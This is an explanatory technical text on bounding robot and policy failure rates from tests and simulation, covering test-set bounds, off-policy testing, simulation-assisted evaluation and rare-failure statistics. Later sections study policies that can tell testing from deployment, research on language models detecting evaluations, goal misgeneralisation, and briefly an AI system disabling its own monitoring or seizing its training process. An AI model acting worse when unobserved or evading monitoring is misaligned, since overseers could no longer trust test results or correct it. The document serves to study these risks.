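Suppose the engineer picks a controller in the simulator, runs it in 100 rooms drawn at random from the customer's building, and sees 8 collisions. She fixed the controller before seeing these rooms, so she needs no prior. With n independent trials and probability at least 1 − δ, the collision rate in the building is at most the largest q for which

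kl(observed rate, q) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

For 99% confidence the right-hand side is ln(100)/100 = 0.0461. At q = 0.187,

kl(0.08, 0.187) = 0.08 ln(0.08/0.187) + 0.92 ln(0.92/0.813) = −0.06793 + 0.11375 = 0.04582,

which is just inside. At q = 0.188 the value is 0.0465, which is outside, so the limit is about 0.19. The KL ball gave 0.28 and colouring gave 0.39, each from a thousand rooms. (The 0.39 covers rooms in any new building, while this test covers only the one she visited.)

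Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, call this the Chernoff test set bound. A sharper version applies when the cost is 0 or 1. The number of collisions in 100 independent rooms then follows a binomial distribution, so the engineer can find the largest collision rate at which the probability of 8 or fewer collisions is still at least 1%, which is 0.166.

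| Calculation for 8 collisions in 100 rooms | Limit at 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| Maurer's bound with a KL divergence of zero | 0.226 |
| Chernoff test set bound | 0.187 |
| Exact binomial bound | 0.166 |

Maurer's bound is the loosest because it includes an extra ln(2√N) term, which is unnecessary for a policy that was not chosen using these data. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) get a slightly lower limit than the exact bound by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. In this example their limit falls between 0.153 and 0.166, depending on the draw, and the engineer may draw only once.

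A policy can't learn from the rooms set aside for a held-out test, which could favor PAC-Bayes when data are scarce. Foong and colleagues looked for such a case in simple classification problems with one input and about 30 to 60 data points. They tuned both the prior and the form of the PAC-Bayes bound to that family of problems. PAC-Bayes then did about as well as a held-out test with the Chernoff bound, but a held-out test with the exact binomial bound still gave better guarantees.

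### When a test is not enough

When the engineer can't get into the building, or it doesn't exist yet, she has only training data and an assumption about the shift. Adaptation bounds that do use scans are often vacuous.

She may also want to compare many policies on the same trials. If she runs all fifty controllers in the 100 rooms, she must divide the allowed probability of error equally among them. If the best one collides in 8 rooms, its exact limit then rises from 0.166 to 0.218, which is tolerable. But if she tests a network, adjusts it and tests it again in the same rooms, the number of candidates soon becomes hard to count, and she needs either fresh rooms or a PAC-Bayes bound.

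The trials themselves can break the i.i.d. assumption. Vincent and colleagues give the examples of running the robot until enough results look good and letting the light change between runs as the sun sets. They advise writing down the number of runs and the rule for sampling starting conditions before the first run.

A test also covers only the conditions that existed when she ran it. If the customer later installs glass partitions, the result of 8 collisions applies only to the building as it was before. Each software update also creates a new policy, which needs its own test and its own share of the allowed error.

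Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, start from a schedule in which the tests get 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on of a fixed total. These shares add up to 1, so the total holds for an unlimited series of updates. With a total of 1%, the tenth test gets about 0.009%, and it needs about twice as many clean runs as a single test at 1% would. (Their full method wastes less, because a test that passes hands its share on to later ones.)

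Their main concern is that testing a new policy may be dangerous, so they test it on logs from a safe policy already in use. As in PB-SAC, importance weights turn the logged costs into an estimate of the new policy's cost. The weight at each step is the product of the ratios between the new policy's and the old policy's probabilities for the actions taken so far. The simulator used to train the new policy can be arbitrarily poor, because its quality affects only how much logged data the test needs.

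The weight is a product over steps, so it can become very large. If the new policy makes every logged action 5% more likely, the weight after 100 steps is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131. The margin has to allow for the largest possible weight, so the method is practical only for policies that differ little from the old one. It also can't evaluate actions that the old policy never takes, so it can't be used for most changes to the engineer's deterministic controllers.

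Tangri and Calliess list four assumptions:

- Costs have a known maximum.
- The weights stay below a known cap.
- Nobody trained or chose the new policy with data from the policy now at work.
- The first policy is safe.

A cap that is too low makes the estimate too low, which is more dangerous than an estimate that is too high. A user can detect this by checking whether the average capped weight is below 1.

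### Adding simulated trials to real ones

Real trials are slow, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) notes that evaluations of robot manipulation often use only 10 to 60. Several recent methods supplement these trials with simulation.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, test a robot in many simulated environments and correct the result using real runs in a few of them. Suppose the engineer's robot collides in 8% of its simulated rooms. She also runs the real robot in 60 of these rooms, and it collides 5 percentage points more often than the simulator predicted for those 60. Her estimate of the real collision rate is 8% + 5% = 13%, and the confidence interval allows for sampling error in both the simulated rate and the correction.

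Simulation narrows the confidence interval only if the difference between paired results varies less than the real results. When real and simulated results vary equally, their correlation must be above 0.5. Badithela and colleagues tested two policies that move toy kitchen objects with a real robot arm, using 60 paired trials and 90% confidence. With a correlation of 0.72, 700 extra simulated objects reduced the interval's width from 0.187 to 0.16, which saved over a quarter of the real trials. With a correlation of 0.59, the saving was about a fifth, and at −0.05 there was none.

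The guarantee assumes that the extra simulated objects come from the same distribution as the real ones. In the experiment, the simulated objects came from public collections of 3D models, while the real ones came from a set of about 120 toys. The paired trials correct errors in the simulator, but not differences between the two sets of objects. If the extra simulated objects are easier to grasp than the toys, the estimated success rate is too high.

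A simulator can reduce the number of real tests further when its results correlate almost perfectly with real ones. In *Sim2Val* (2025), where the correlation was 0.995, 138 paired driving scenes gave as narrow an interval as 807 real scenes. Badithela and colleagues warn, however, that intervals from this type of method can be too narrow because they depend on a variance estimated from few samples.

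Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, need no pairs. They use the betting game from the shift detectors and play it against each possible failure rate. To test whether the collision rate could be 30%, the engineer starts with a capital of 1 and bets that collisions are rarer. One possible bet multiplies her capital by 1.3 after a clean run and by 0.3 after a collision. If the rate really is 30%, the average multiplier is 0.7 × 1.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 1, so the game is fair and the threshold of 100 applies as before. Eighteen clean runs in a row take her capital past 100 and rule out 30%. With a bolder bet she would need only thirteen, but she would lose all her capital at the first collision.

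Simulators help an evaluator decide how much to bet. Only real runs change her capital, so a bad simulator leads to poor bets and a wide interval, but the interval is still valid. She can also stop whenever she likes. Chen and Weng compare their intervals with those of nine other methods and report an average reduction in width of 52%, but only 32% with 30 trials or fewer and 10% with ten or fewer. The reduction relative to the best of the nine may be smaller.

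Scoring partial progress can reduce the number of trials needed by more than simulation does. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), graded scores can establish a difference between policies in 18 trials when success-or-failure scores would take 80. As with the drone's manoeuvres, though, a good average score doesn't show how often a policy succeeds.

### What an average leaves out

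If a policy fails with probability p, the probability that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Certifying at 95% confidence that p is at most 1/10,000 requires this probability to be at most 0.05 when p = 1/10,000, which takes 29,956 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total required rises to about 47,400.

The number of clean cases needed to show that a failure rate is below p grows as 1/p. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) gives 299 for a failure rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, and *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives about three billion for one in a billion. Kalra and Paddock (2016) found in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Existing fleets would need tens or hundreds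 of years to drive that far.

Simulated trials take less time. If the best of fifty controllers completes about 135,000 simulated rooms without a collision, Maurer's bound limits its collision rate in simulation to 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. The simulated vehicle could drive through that many rooms in under half an hour. But when failures are rare, the limit is very sensitive to distribution shift. A shift of B = 0.01 raised the engineer's limit only from 13% to 18%. The same shift raises a limit of 1 in 10,000 to about 38 in 10,000. At such low rates, the simulator's differences from the building matter far more than sampling error.

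Proving that a program is safe on some inputs can reduce the number of trials needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* considers programs for which symbolic reasoning has shown that most inputs are safe. Suppose an engineer could prove that her robot never collides except in rooms with ramps, which make up 1% of rooms. To show that it fails in at most 0.01% of all rooms, she would only have to show that it fails in at most 1% of rooms with ramps. That takes 299 clean runs in rooms with ramps instead of 30,000 in all rooms. She also has to know how common ramps are, and if she estimates this, she has to allow for error in the estimate.

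Another option is to extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each query in a small test is to produce a harmful response, then uses the upper tail of these probabilities to forecast the risk over far more queries. This gives a forecast instead of a bound. The forecast depends on the tail having the assumed shape and on future queries resembling the test queries.

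Even a correct limit on the average collision rate can allow very poor performance in some environments. If 10% of the building's rooms have ramps, a limit of 13% allows the robot to collide on every ramp. A guarantee for ramps needs enough runs on ramps. A low collision rate can also produce many collisions if the robots make enough crossings. At 1 collision in 10,000 crossings, a fleet that makes 100,000 crossings a day averages ten collisions a day.

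For graded costs, Vincent and colleagues recommend bounding the whole distribution, because a policy with a good average may have a long tail of poor runs. With 100 runs and 99% confidence, a standard inequality for distributions has a margin of 15 percentage points. If 95 runs finish within a minute, at least 80% of new runs will too, and the same margin holds for every other time limit at once. (They use a slightly tighter version.)

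### Policies that can tell training from deployment

The total variation distance V between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. "This policy collides" is an event, so every policy satisfies

collision rate in deployment ≤ collision rate in training + V.

A policy can reach this limit. Let A be the event whose probability differs most between training and deployment, such as "the room has glass walls". If a policy recognises A from its sensors and collides exactly when A occurs, its collision rate rises by V. When training and deployment have nothing in common, V is 1, and a policy that never collides in training can collide in every deployment environment. A PAC-Bayes bound on its collision rate in training would still be correct and close to zero.

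Given equal numbers of training and deployment environments, the best possible classifier identifies which kind it is seeing with probability (1 + V)/2. If some classifier is right 90% of the time on each kind, a policy that contains it could fail in 10% of training environments and 90% of deployment environments. Pinsker's inequality limits V to √(B/2), so an engineer who relies on the B of 0.0819 in the robust example is claiming that no classifier could tell a training room from one in the building with more than about 60% accuracy.

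A policy can behave this way without being deceptive. Suppose the robot has to deliver parcels to a marked shelf, which stands beside a window in every training room. A policy that has learned to go to the window gets a perfect score. In a building where the shelf stands elsewhere, the policy still crosses the room skilfully but leaves the parcel at the window.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where the policy competently pursues the wrong goal in the new environments. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) credits the idea to Shah and colleagues and to Langosco and colleagues, and contrasts it with capability misgeneralisation, where the policy becomes incompetent. The difference matters because a better model of how actions affect the world helps an incompetent policy, but it can make a policy with the wrong goal pursue that goal more effectively.

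In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels designed to encourage generalisation. The agents still failed in slightly modified versions of the games. More varied training reduced these failures because it helped agents tell the real goal from features that usually accompany it.

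A little variety may not be enough when training minimises average loss. If the shelf stands away from the window in 0.5% of training rooms, the wrong goal adds only 0.005 to that average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead studies training that minimises the worst expected regret, where regret is the gap between what a policy achieves in an environment and the best any policy could achieve there. A failure in those rare rooms then counts in full. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately optimises the average, but not when it approximately minimises worst-case regret. In simple grid worlds, regret-based training was more robust, although it didn't always find a policy that met the objective. The method still can't correct a mistake that shows up only in environments the training program never generates.

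A more worrying possibility is that a language model may recognise when it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which models read 1,000 transcripts and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models acting as agents. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. An AUROC of 0.95 is possible only if V between the two sets of transcripts is at least 0.68, so a model with this ability could in principle fail 68 percentage points more often in use than in tests.

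In all six models studied in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts using the model's internal activity, with an AUROC above 0.7. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of one model. When asked afterwards, the newer version identified tests 45.5% of the time and the older one 12.5%. But without prompting, the newer version mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for the older one. Searching transcripts for such remarks is therefore a poor way to find out whether a model has noticed that it is being tested.

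These figures measure how well models can detect that they are being tested. They don't show that models behave worse when they think nobody is testing them, and *EvalDetectBench* explicitly leaves that question aside. But a developer who wants to extend a test result to deployment has to rule out that possibility. The most direct way is to score a random sample of real deployment runs, chosen after they finish so that the system can't tell during a run whether it will be scored.

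### Learning from deployment failures

Some alignment researchers argue that distribution shift matters less if training continues on deployment data. Suppose a robot collides in every room of a new building until engineers retrain it after 50 rooms. Over 10,000 rooms, those 50 collisions add half a percentage point to the average collision rate. Regret bounds like the one behind DAgger support this argument because they don't assume that new data resemble old data. For neural networks, whose loss is not convex, the support for this argument is mostly empirical.

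Retraining a policy after it fails works when each failure is tolerable and someone notices it. That may be true of collisions with chairs, but not if one collision can kill a person. Retraining also fails if the first serious error prevents further correction, for example if an AI system disables its own monitoring or takes control of the training process. The relevant quantity is then the probability of even one such failure. This probability is hard to bound by testing, as the calculation for rare failures shows, and tests are uninformative if the policy can tell deployment from testing.

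### A cost that scores the wrong thing

All of these bounds limit only the loss that someone specified. A controller that never moves is useless, but if it is one of the engineer's fifty, it collides in none of the thousand rooms, so the engineer would select it with a correct limit of about 1.3% on its collision rate.

Less obvious errors are more dangerous. Suppose a bumper sensor records collisions but misses light contact with people. The engineer can have someone watch videos of 200 runs chosen at random from those the sensor scored as clean. If the reviewer finds no missed collision, the engineer can be 99% confident that at most 2.3% of clean scores are wrong, and she can add 2.3 percentage points to her limit. She should have runs of the final policy reviewed, because choosing the policy with the best measured result favours policies that benefit from measurement errors. The review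 will still miss any harm that the reviewer doesn't recognise.

### A checklist

| What to check | What to ask | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of data | Is each data point an environment, a run or a step, and what do the points share? | Someone counted time steps, or rooms with the same floor plan, as independent |
| N | How many independent points remain after allowing for clusters, time and weights? | The guarantee uses the raw count |
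| Prior | Who fixed it, when, and with which data? | Someone adjusted it until the bound looked good, or the pretraining data may include the training environments |
| New environments | Which distribution does the guarantee cover, and could a policy tell it from training? | The guarantee promises "unseen environments" without saying how they arise |
| B or the weights | Did they come from measurements, with a margin for error, or from a guess? | Nobody can say what would make B too small |
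| Policy certified | Is it the policy that will run, scored by the cost that matters? | The developers certified random draws but installed the average network, or bounded a substitute for the real cost |
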